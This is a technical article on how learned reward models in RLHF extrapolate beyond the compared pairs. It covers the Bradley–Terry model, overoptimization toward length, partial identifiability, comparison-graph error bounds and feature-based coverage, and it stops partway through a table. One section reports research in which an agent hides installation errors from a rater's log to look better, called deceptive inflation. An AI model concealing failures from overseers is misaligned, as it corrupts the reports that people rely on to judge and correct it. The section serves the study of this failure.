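# Query coverage and how learned reward models extrapolate beyond compared behaviors

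## Reward models and the comparisons they are trained on

A reward model is a learned function that predicts which behaviors raters prefer by giving each one a numerical score. A behavior may be a response to a prompt, or it may be a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions of a robot or a game-playing program. Developers train the reward model on comparisons in which a rater picks one of two behaviors. They then adjust a policy, the system that produces the behavior, so that its behavior scores well. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model.

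The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known after OpenAI credited it in the announcement of ChatGPT. Developers now combine it with imitation of example answers and with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result, as Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Learned scores matter most for tasks that a program cannot check.

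Raters judge very few of the behaviors that a reward model later scores. Even well-resourced projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgments, according to the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026). Developers can get more by using another language model as the rater. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, trained on about a million pairs by Lambert's count. Both numbers are tiny compared with the range of responses a language model can produce, so nearly every score in use is an extrapolation. How far to trust that score depends on which pairs the raters saw.

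### Where the method came from

Learning reward models from human feedback predates modern language models. TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone described in 2009, learned a reward model from scores that a person gave to an agent's actions. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) used rankings instead. It was motivated by swarm robotics, where an expert cannot write down a reward for the single robot or demonstrate the right behavior, but can tell which of two demonstrations is better. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the algorithm fits a weighted sum of trajectory features to the rankings. On two small test problems, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy.

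In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the approach up to neural networks. Raters compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. At the same time, the policy trained on the reward model's current scores, and the researchers kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed, and with human raters the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 queries (pairs of clips submitted for comparison).

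Raters in these experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The reason to train a reward model is that it reduces the feedback needed by scoring behavior that no rater has judged. The approach also depended on collecting new comparisons as the policy changed, since a reward model fitted only to early comparisons captured just part of the goal.

### From choices to scores

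A choice between two behaviors is not yet a score for either. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 proposal from statistics: the chance of preferring one behavior is the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores. With r for the score,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two behaviors' reward scores differ by 1, there is a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring one, and a difference of 2 raises that chance to 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win.

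| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted chance of the rater's choice | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

The last column holds the training loss for a single comparison, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Minimizing the average loss over the dataset yields the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. Each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.88 when the chosen behavior's score trails by 2 and 0.12 when it leads by 2. For language models, r is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into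 one number.

Real raters may not follow the formula. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences. They also make mistakes, however large the difference in scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when raters' choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry formula, training converges on the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to their true choice probabilities. The measure of closeness weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data, so a pair that never occurs has no weight. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for raters whose choices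 followed the formula and 6.6 points for raters whose choices did not.

### Two uses, and where they lead

Most developers use the scores for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The policy earns the reward model's score but pays a cost for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

maximize: average score − β × KL(policy, reference policy).

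KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) brought this set-up to language models and stated that one purpose of the penalty was to keep the policy near "the range where r is valid". Zhao (2026) derives the exact solution in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*. Each response's probability under the ideal policy is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by e^(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

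In best-of-n, the developer draws n responses, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without training the policy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the distance between best-of-n and the original policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 draws and 5.9 for a thousand. In rejection sampling, a closely related method, the developer also fine-tunes the policy on the winning responses. Direct preference optimization fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, with a score implied by the policy's own probabilities, so it too has to extrapolate from the compared pairs.

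All of these methods favor high scores wherever they occur. Zhao gives the example of length. Raters often prefer detailed answers because terse ones leave out important qualifications, and a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. In an illustration with invented numbers, raters have compared answers of 100 to 300 words, and the reward model has learned to add one point per hundred words. The reference policy writes 300-word answers, except for about one in 400 that runs to 900 words.

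The long answer scores 6 points higher than the short one. At β = 2, the KL-penalized policy still writes the long answer only a twentieth as often as the short one. At β = 1 the two are equally common, because the long answer is about 400 times rarer under the reference policy and its higher score multiplies its relative frequency by e^6, or about 400. At β = 0.5 the long answer is about 400 times as common as the short one. Best-of-n sampling also favors the long answer more as n grows. A 900-word answer appears in about 4% of batches of 16 and 92% of batches of 1,000, and it is selected whenever it appears.

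No rater has compared a 900-word answer with anything, but a score gap of 6 predicts that 99.8% of raters would choose it over the 300-word version. If raters would find it padded, the score has gone up while quality has gone down, which is called overoptimization. The policy only has to produce an unusual response occasionally for optimization to make the high-scoring ones more common, so this can happen without the policy having any information about how the reward model works.

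### Coverage

Whether a reward model's prediction deserves trust depends on coverage, which is how well a set of comparisons determines the score differences that matter for the behaviors to be scored. The covered region is the set of behaviors whose score differences the comparisons determine to a stated accuracy.

The same dataset can cover one use of a reward model and not another. Suppose two features, correctness and length, decide the score, and raters only ever compared answers of equal length. Each comparison gives information about the difference between the two answers' features, and here the length difference is always zero, so the data doesn't show how length affects the score. The comparisons may still determine the value of correctness very precisely. They would then cover picking the best of several drafts that are all 200 words long, but not training a policy that is free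 to choose its own length.

Pukdee and colleagues define a measure called connectivity, which depends on the compared pairs, the class of score functions available to the learner, and the distribution of behaviors on which the scores will be used. Connectivity is low when two score functions in the class nearly agree on the compared pairs but differ widely on the behaviors of interest, because the learner then has little basis in the data for choosing between them.

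They also computed connectivity for real data. They trained the same simple scoring layer on top of a fixed language model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and tested all four versions on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following responses. Accuracy was 82.2% after training on UltraFeedback's own training pairs, 78.4% with SHP, and 74.8% and 74.0% with the two datasets weighted toward safety, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. The safety datasets also had the lowest connectivity to the test pairs, which is consistent with the theory.

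Connectivity matched performance only loosely, though. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but performed no worse, while SHP had the highest connectivity but performed worse than UltraFeedback, whose pairs produced wider score gaps. The test labels came from another reward model, not people. The experiment also varied the data but not the use, and the safety datasets might well have performed better than the others on a test of dangerous requests.

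### Three reasons a score can be wrong off the data

Sometimes no number of comparisons can determine the scores. Zhao proves a simple case in which adding any constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves every predicted choice between those responses unchanged, and the constant can differ for each prompt. These shifts do not affect best-of-n or the KL-penalized policy, because both weigh each response only against other responses to the same prompt.

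Other uses of a reward model depend on score differences between prompts. Lambert gives a rejection-sampling example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response per prompt selects one for every prompt, while keeping the five highest scores overall selects two for one prompt and none for another. The second selection depends on how scores compare between prompts, but raters who compare responses only within prompts give no information about that. This is a case of partial identifiability, where several reward functions fit the data equally well however much data there is.

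More often, comparisons could determine the score, but too few relevant ones have been collected. Zhao imagines a rater who prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. We can't tell from that choice how much the rater valued caution, how much they valued brevity, or how they would judge two long answers. More comparisons of the right kind would resolve this uncertainty, which is called epistemic uncertainty. It differs from the noise in raters' choices, which leads the same rater to choose differently when shown the same pair again. The uncertainty about the 900-word answer is epistemic because raters never saw an answer longer than 300 words.

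Suppose instead that raters in that example had compared padded answers with concise, complete ones at every length up to 900 words, and had consistently chosen the concise ones. The data would then be adequate, and a reward model that still favored length would have generalized wrongly from them. This can happen when length is easy for a network to pick up and predicts most of the other choices in the dataset. Collecting more comparisons may do little to fix this, and changing the model or its training is more likely to help. All three errors can look alike from the outside, as a high score for a behavior that does not deserve it, so a team can easily spend its labeling budget on a problem that labels cannot fix.

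To establish where a reward model can be trusted, developers therefore have to work out first what comparisons could determine even with unlimited data, and then which score differences the collected comparisons do determine. They then choose further queries and check that these beat random ones. For behavior that remains unjudged, they need to estimate uncertainty, test the reward model outside its comparisons, and explain what sets the scores where there is no data. Only then can they optimize a policy without leaving the covered region, collect new comparisons as the policy changes, and decide how far beyond the compared pairs to rely on the scores.

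## Working out what comparisons can settle even with unlimited data

A reward function can remain only partially identifiable, meaning that other reward functions fit the data equally well, even if raters judge every possible pair of behaviors so often that chance no longer affects the choice frequencies. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions remain possible given several kinds of data, and when the ambiguity matters.

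They consider an environment with finitely many states and actions. After each action the environment moves to a next state with fixed probabilities, which make up its dynamics. A reward function gives a number to each transition, meaning the current state, the action and the next state taken together. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with each later step discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

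return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the return is the score of the whole behavior.

### A test for whether the data is enough

Let f(R) be the data that raters would produce if R were the true reward function. With unlimited comparisons, f(R) is the complete table of choice probabilities. If two reward functions have the same f(R), no dataset of this kind can distinguish them. The invariance partition of the data source groups together all reward functions that have the same f(R).

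Each use of a reward function also partitions the possible reward functions, by grouping those that give the same result. Let g(R) be that result, such as the set of best policies. The data source suffices for the use if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Developers then don't need to know which of the reward functions that fit the data is the true one, because they all give the same result.

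A data source may produce the same data whether or not every reward is doubled. That data is enough to find the best policy, which doubling doesn't change, but it is not enough for training with a KL penalty of fixed weight β, where doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

### What noisy comparisons determine

Raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula make more mistakes when two returns are close, so their error rate gives away the size of the gap. Inverting the formula gives

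return(A) − return(B) = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability of choosing A.

Skalse and colleagues use this to prove that noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments determine the reward of every transition except those that cannot occur. In the proof, they compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, so the difference in return is that transition's reward.

Christiano and colleagues, like most later projects, asked raters to compare pairs of clips of about the same length. Adding a constant to every reward then raises both returns equally and leaves every choice probability unchanged. The constant is harmless if the task always lasts equally long, but it can change which behavior is best if the length varies. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and a robot can reach its goal in 3 steps or in 10, for returns of −3 and −10. Adding 2 to every reward changes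 the returns to 3 and 10, so the slower route now has the higher return.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) lists three cases where comparisons based on summed reward fail to identify a suitable reward function. The cases are varying task length, raters who make no errors, and clips of a single transition, which contain no later reward and so give no information about discounting. The apparent conflict with Skalse and colleagues arises because the two papers differ in which pairs raters may see, with Knox and colleagues requiring clips of equal length.

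### Potential shaping in three states

When raters compare only whole trajectories from a starting state, Skalse and colleagues prove that two things stay free. One is the reward of every unreachable transition, meaning one that no trajectory from a starting state includes. The other is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward to

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

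The potential of a terminal state, where the task ends, must be zero.

Suppose there are three states, Start, Middle and End, with γ = 0.9. The policy can go from Start to End directly or through Middle. Middle has a potential of 5, and the other two states have a potential of 0.

| Transition | Original reward | Change | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start → Middle | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = +4.5 | 4.5 |
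| Middle → End | 10 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |
| Start → End | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The route through Middle originally returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. After shaping, it returns 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The direct route returns 8 in both cases, so raters choose the route through Middle 73% of the time under either reward function. Shaping adds Middle's potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure, and after discounting the two terms cancel, whatever the size of the potential.

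The individual rewards have changed a lot. The shaped version appears to reward reaching Middle for its own sake, while the original gives no credit for it. Comparing single steps would distinguish the two, because raters would prefer Middle → End to Start → End 88% of the time under the original rewards and only 5% of the time under the shaped ones.

Potential shaping never changes which policies are best, even if the dynamics change. This ambiguity therefore doesn't matter to someone who only wants the best policy, but it does matter to a researcher who reads the learned rewards as an account of what people value.

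A potential at the starting state lowers every return from that state by the same amount. With a potential of 3 at Start, the two routes return 6 and 5 instead of 9 and 8. If an environment has several starting states and raters compare trajectories across them, those states must all have the same potential, or some choices would change. The theorem includes this condition, but language-model datasets usually don't meet it.

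### Offsets between prompts

In a chatbot, the prompt is the starting state and the response is the rest of the trajectory. Raters nearly always compare two responses to the same prompt. Nothing then ties the starting potentials together, and each prompt x can have its own offset c(x), the free constant in Zhao's proof. The offset cancels in every comparison:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

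More generally, as *ResponseRank* (2025) notes, scores are comparable only between items that comparisons connect.

The offsets are harmless in KL-penalized training, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) also proves. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that the offsets also don't affect the ranking of whole policies by average score, because every policy answers the same prompts and its average therefore shifts by the same amount.

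The offsets do matter when a developer selects responses across prompts, as in Lambert's rejection-sampling example. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used reward models to select the top 30% of responses to 378 prompts, then checked how helpful human annotators had rated them on a scale from 0 to 4. The responses selected by six open reward models averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each reward score the average score of other, separately generated responses to the same prompt. This changes only the offsets, so every ranking within a prompt stays the same. The average human rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

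The raw offsets therefore carried useful information about which prompts had good responses. Three of the six models were trained on pairwise preferences, with a loss that does not constrain the offset, and they lost 0.15 to 0.33 points. The offsets were probably informative because a network applies the same learned features to every prompt, so whatever raises a score on one prompt raises it on others, but the comparisons do not guarantee this.

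Other kinds of data can fix the offsets:

- **Ratings.** Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match each prompt's average rating. In the larger of two sizes, this improved the selected responses by 0.12 points over training without the averages, even though accuracy within prompts slipped from 76.1% to 75.3%.
- **Comparisons across prompts.** In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), these produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons did, especially where the responses to each prompt were much alike. The rater was another reward model, and people may find it harder to say whether a poem is better than a tax answer.
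- **Absolute thresholds.** *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats each response as having an average score and a spread. Comparisons cannot identify the two, but the probabilities that a response clears two fixed quality thresholds can.

### When raters reveal only the order

Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores does not affect the choice between policies, but multiplying them by a different factor for each prompt can. If score differences on one prompt count ten times as much as those on another, a policy should give up a lot on the second to gain a little on the first. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the scale can be inferred only from how often raters mistakenly pick the lower return, so a rater who always picks the higher return reveals only the order.

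Suppose a noiseless rater prefers A to B and B to C. The scores could be 2, 0.8 and 0, or 2, 1.2 and 0. If the policy must choose between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C, which is worth 1 on average, it should take the coin flip under the first set of scores and B under the second. Comparisons from noisy raters would distinguish the two sets, because these raters would choose B over C 69% of the time under the first and 77% under the second.

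Skalse and colleagues find that error-free comparisons determine less about the reward function than noisy ones do, and cannot identify the best policy in some stochastic environments. Asking raters to choose between gambles would recover the missing information, except for the reward's overall scale, any potential shaping, and its values on unreachable transitions.

How much the noise conveys is open to dispute. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling error with removing dangerous medical advice. Raters would prefer the improved answer nearly every time in both cases, so the formula assigns the two improvements about the same value. Most datasets also contain only one judgment per pair, which isn't enough to calculate a frequency. A reward model can pool similar pairs to estimate one, but the estimate then depends on which pairs the model treats as similar.

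They also prove that no algorithm given only within-prompt orderings can always pick the policy people prefer. Two policies might differ on two prompts, with each policy better on one of them. Two people may agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, and so prefer different policies. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm must pick the same policy for both people and will be wrong for one of them.

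Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay for the better response. Five raters gave more than 25,000 amounts and reported that each judgment took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In 401 cases where two policies differed on only three prompts, training on the amounts favored the rater's preferred policy 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training only on which response the rater preferred.

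The evidence from full-scale training is weaker. The two methods favored the better response in 51.6% and 51.1% of new pairs, barely above chance, although the gap grew to about 4 points when pairs were weighted by the stated amount. The raters never paid, and stated amounts may differ from what people would really give up.

### Moving a learned reward to a new environment

A developer may train a reward model in a simulator and use it on a real robot. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong negative result for this case, starting from simple arithmetic.

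Suppose an action leads to state X 90% of the time and to state Y 10% of the time, and the true reward is 1 either way. A reward of 0 for X and 10 for Y has the same average, so data that depends only on averages cannot distinguish the two reward functions. If a new environment makes X and Y equally likely, the averages become 1 and 5.

The gap can be as large as one likes. With rewards of 26.25 for X and −226.25 for Y, the old average is still 1 and the new one is −100. In general, one needs two numbers x and y such that

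0.9x + 0.1y = 1 and 0.5x + 0.5y = L,

and a solution exists for every L. The theorem extends this to every state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed, even slightly. For each of them the learned reward can have any average at all in the new environment and still fit the old data perfectly.

The theorem applies to any data that can be computed from the Q-function, which gives the expected return after each action in each state. The main example is demonstrations by an expert who plans ahead. Comparisons based on actual returns can't be computed from the Q-function, because a rater who compares a trajectory through X with one through Y reveals whether their rewards differ by 0 or by 10. The danger with such comparisons is that they don't determine the reward for transitions that were impossible or unreachable in the old environment. For example, if a robot learned on dry floors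 and now works on ice, no comparison has determined the reward for skidding.

The result also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, there is nothing to shift between X and Y, and the theorem no longer applies. Many researchers define rewards this way, but that helps only if raters also judge behavior by the current state and action alone. A passenger, for example, cares whether the car stopped as well as whether the driver braked.

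### Raters who judge decisions

Everything so far assumes that raters choose according to summed reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no simple model of human behavior will ever be free of error, so it is more useful to ask how much error the inferred reward can tolerate. They analyze demonstrations, but the same concern applies to comparisons.

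Knox and colleagues give a case where summed reward looks like the wrong model of human preferences. One clip ends just before a speeding car crashes into a brick wall. In another, a car avoids such a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

They propose that raters judge by regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Where actions have certain outcomes,

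regret = V(first state) − [summed reward + V(last state)],

where V is the best return obtainable from a state. Suppose each step costs 1 and a robot starts 5 steps from its goal, so V is −5. Two steps toward the goal cost 2 and leave V at −3, for a regret of 0. Two steps away also cost 2 but leave V at −7, for a regret of 4. Raters who sum rewards would be indifferent between the clips. Raters who judge by regret would pick the first 98% of the time.

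Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid-world task and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. Modeling preferences with regret also led to policies that matched people's preferences better. The task was deterministic, and the regret model assumes that raters recognize good decisions, which is less plausible when they lack expertise.

Developers who mistake regret for summed reward when interpreting comparisons may still learn a reward with the right optimal policies. For a single step, minus the regret is r + V(next state) − V(current state), which is the true reward after potential shaping with V as the potential (and γ = 1), so the best policies are the same. However, comparisons between clips of equal length also leave a constant per step undetermined, and that constant can make a robot delay finishing its task.

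Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the correct optimal policies, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites this as an advantage of the regret model. The guarantee covers the environment in which the raters judged. Where outcomes depend on chance, regret can be computed from the Q-function, so Skalse and colleagues' transfer theorem applies to it. Raters who discount luck therefore provide less information about the outcomes themselves, which a developer needs when the probabilities change.

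### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may also see only part of what a policy did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who form a belief about the rest and choose based on the return they expect. A standard reward model trained on these choices learns how good a behavior looks to the raters.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the agent may have skipped it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. When raters rarely suspect a hidden failure, hiding errors earns the highest score. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default, and suspicious raters push the agent to produce verbose logs that they would rather not read.

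Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better because raters overestimate it more. The second is overjustification, where the policy gives up true return to keep raters from underestimating it. They prove that if events fully determine what raters see, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

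Knowing exactly what raters believe does not always make it possible to recover the return from their comparisons. Suppose a log shows a successful installation, and the rater thinks it equally likely that error messages were on or off. Only the average of the two returns affects the rater's choices. If that average is 4, the returns could both be 4, or they could be 8 with messages on and 0 with them off. They could also be 0 with messages on and 8 with them off, in which case the best policy is to suppress the messages. By the general theorem, comparisons determine the return up to a constant plus any function that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

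In four simulated settings, the standard method never found the best policy, while a version given the raters' beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted leftover ambiguity there. They also prove that without such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the return. Learning what raters believe is the harder problem, since beliefs differ between people and nobody holds a belief about every detail of a complex environment.

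### Choosing robustly among the rewards that fit

Skalse and colleagues' test has a yes-or-no answer, and a single awkward reward function is enough to make it no. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose to measure the damage instead. They call the set of all reward functions that fit the feedback the feasible set. Existing methods typically take whichever member the training procedure happens to reach and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli choose the output x whose worst loss over the whole set is smallest:

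choose x to minimize the maximum of loss(R, x) over all R in the feasible set.

The loss that remains in the worst case, which they call the uninformativeness of the feedback, tells the developer how badly things could go.

Their example has three actions and two reward functions that fit.

| Action | Reward under R₁ | Reward under R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two reward functions disagree about the best action, so the data fails the test. But always taking action 1 loses at most 0.1, which may be acceptable. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that mixing actions 1 and 2 equally would be better, but this appears to be a slip, since the equal mix loses 0.5 under R₁. The best mix takes action 1 about 91% of the time and lowers the worst-case loss only from 0.1 to 0.09.

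They also built an algorithm to estimate how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences allowed by any reward function consistent with the feedback, then reports the midpoint. In a simulated road with three kinds of object and six pieces of feedback, the difference could lie anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm reported 0.20, and the true difference was 0.39. Its worst-case error was 0.82, compared with 1.64 for a method that might pick a reward function at one extreme when the true difference was at the other.

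Taking the midpoint would give this halving for any interval. In this case the midpoint was also close to the truth, with an error of 0.19. A value drawn uniformly at random from the interval would have an average error of 0.43 and would be closer to the truth than the midpoint less than a quarter of the time. Even so, the interval includes zero, so the feedback had not settled which policy was better. The main practical benefit of the interval is that the developer learns this, whereas a single learned reward function would have given one number without any warning that the question was still open.

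The worst case also depends on limits the developer sets. Lazzati and Metelli restrict rewards to between 0 and 1. Without such a limit, the worst-case loss could be infinite if the feedback leaves a reward undetermined. Pessimistic methods use similar worst-case reasoning to guard against errors from limited data.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the feasible set. The algorithm treats each comparison as a strict constraint, so one mistaken choice or a wrong assumption about how raters judge can exclude the true reward function. If raters preferred the car that escaped the wall, but the algorithm treats their choices as comparisons of summed rewards, it will rule out their true reward function and report a worst-case error that is too small.

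## Measuring which score differences the collected comparisons pin down

A real dataset of comparisons determines some score differences far more precisely than others, even when unlimited comparisons would determine all of them. This precision depends mostly on which pairs raters saw and only a little on how they answered, so developers can work out much of it before collecting any judgments.

### The comparison graph

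In the simplest case, each behavior's score is a separate parameter. The comparisons then form a graph in which each behavior is a node and each comparison is an edge between two nodes. If this graph splits into separate components, the data don't determine how scores in one component relate to scores in another, just as comparisons within prompts don't determine the offsets between prompts. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore assume a connected graph and study how its shape affects the error.

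Even a connected graph may not give finite scores. If some group of behaviors has never lost to the rest, raising the whole group's scores always reduces the training loss. Ford proved in 1957 that the best-fitting scores are finite exactly when, for every way of dividing the behaviors into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other.

The Laplacian of the graph, L, is a matrix that records how often raters compared each pair. If v assigns a number to each behavior, then

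v′Lv = the sum of (v_i − v_j)² over all comparisons of i with j.

If v is the vector of errors in the learned scores, the sum measures how much those errors change the score differences that raters judged. Among errors that average zero and whose squares add up to 1, the smallest possible sum is the Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂. (The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because shifting all scores equally changes no score differences.) If λ₂ is zero, the graph is disconnected. If it is small, some pattern of errors barely changes the judged differences and is therefore hard to detect from the data. Shah and colleagues prove that the expected total squared error for d behaviors is at most a constant times d/λ₂.

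One number cannot describe every pair, though, and Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, notes that most bounds of this kind miss the correct error rates. Chen instead treats the graph as an electrical circuit in which each comparison is a resistor of one ohm. Resistances in a chain add up, while parallel links add their conductances, which are the reciprocals. Ten comparisons of the same pair therefore have a resistance of 1/10, and a chain of nine such links has a resistance of 9/10. The effective resistance R between two behaviors gives the approximate standard error of their score difference. If raters' choices are all close to 50–50,

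standard error ≈ 2√R.

Comparisons provide less information about the size of a score difference when raters mostly agree. A comparison that raters would split 88 to 12 provides less than half as much information as one they would split evenly.

Suppose a developer has ten equally good behaviors and spreads 315 comparisons evenly over the pairs in one of four layouts.

| Layout | Comparisons per pair used | λ₂ | Standard error, directly compared pair | Standard error, farthest pair |
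|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 7 | 70 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Star: one behavior against each of the others | 35 | 35 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Two groups of five, joined by one pair | 15 | 4.5 | 0.33 within a group | 0.69 |
| Chain: each behavior against the next | 35 | 3.4 | 0.34 | 1.01 |

Neighbors in the chain are as well determined as any pair in the full layout, even though λ₂ is twenty times smaller, and only distant pairs are less well determined. The gap between layouts widens with more behaviors. Shah and colleagues show that with n comparisons of d behaviors, the worst-case total squared error grows like d²/n for the full layout and the star, but at least like d³/n for the chain and the two joined groups. With 100 behaviors, a chain may need on the order of 100 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

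*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) proves that the achievable error scales with the square root of the comparison graph's resistance, and that no algorithm can improve on this scaling by more than logarithmic factors.

However, raters don't have to compare very different behaviors directly. Chen considers behaviors arranged along a line, where raters can compare only those at most r places apart. Once r reaches about the square root of the number of behaviors (100 places for 10,000 behaviors, up to a constant factor), the score difference between the two ends can be estimated almost as accurately as the difference between neighbors. This is because many short chains of comparisons then connect the ends, and their errors average out.

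The resistance between two behaviors is not quite the whole story for the pair. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove a bound for almost any layout, provided that the true scores stay within a fixed range and λ₂ is large enough. With N behaviors, the error in a score difference is at most a constant times

√(R log N) + (log N)²/λ₂.

The bound depends on the pair's resistance R and on λ₂, which is a property of the whole graph. In a weakly connected graph the λ₂ term can dominate, so the bound no longer guarantees a small error for a pair with low resistance.

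### Features and widths

In language-model datasets, most responses appear in only a few comparisons, all with responses to the same prompt. The comparison graph is therefore a collection of small disconnected pieces, and it gives no information about responses outside it. A reward model can score a new response only because it represents that response by features shared with responses already compared.

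Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze scores that are weighted sums of d fixed features. For a language model, the features are usually the internal state just before the final layer. A comparison then gives information only about the feature difference x, the vector obtained by subtracting one response's features from the other's. The covariance of the feature differences in a dataset of n comparisons is

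Σ = (1/n) × the sum of xx′ over all comparisons,

where xx′ is the matrix of products of x's entries. Let e be the learned weights minus the true ones. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(e′Σe) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

The left side is the root-mean-square error of the predicted score differences on the compared pairs. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound on this error. C is a constant that the theorem does not specify, and γ is the slope of the sigmoid at the largest score difference the model allows. That slope falls from 0.25 at a difference of 0 to 0.018 at a difference of 4, which makes the bound 14 times looser.

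This bound concerns the compared pairs. To extend it to any other pair, one multiplies by the width of the feature difference:

width(x) = √(x′Σ⁻¹x).

If a pair has a width of 10, the error in its score difference is at most ten times the root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. If raters compared only answers of equal length, any pair that differs in length has infinite width. Zhu and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ so that the width in such cases is large but finite.

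The comparison graph is the special case in which every behavior has its own feature. Σ is then the Laplacian divided by n, and the squared width is n times the effective resistance. The approximate standard error for near-even choices becomes 2 × width/√n.

### A well-covered answer that nobody compared

Zhu and colleagues give an example with four answers to one prompt, each described by three features. Suppose the first feature marks answers full of jargon and the second marks answers that include a worked example. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. The third feature is zero for all four answers and is included only to make the weights sum to zero, as the theory requires.

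| Answer | Features | True score |
|---|---|---|
| a1: jargon, with an example | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a2: jargon, no example | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
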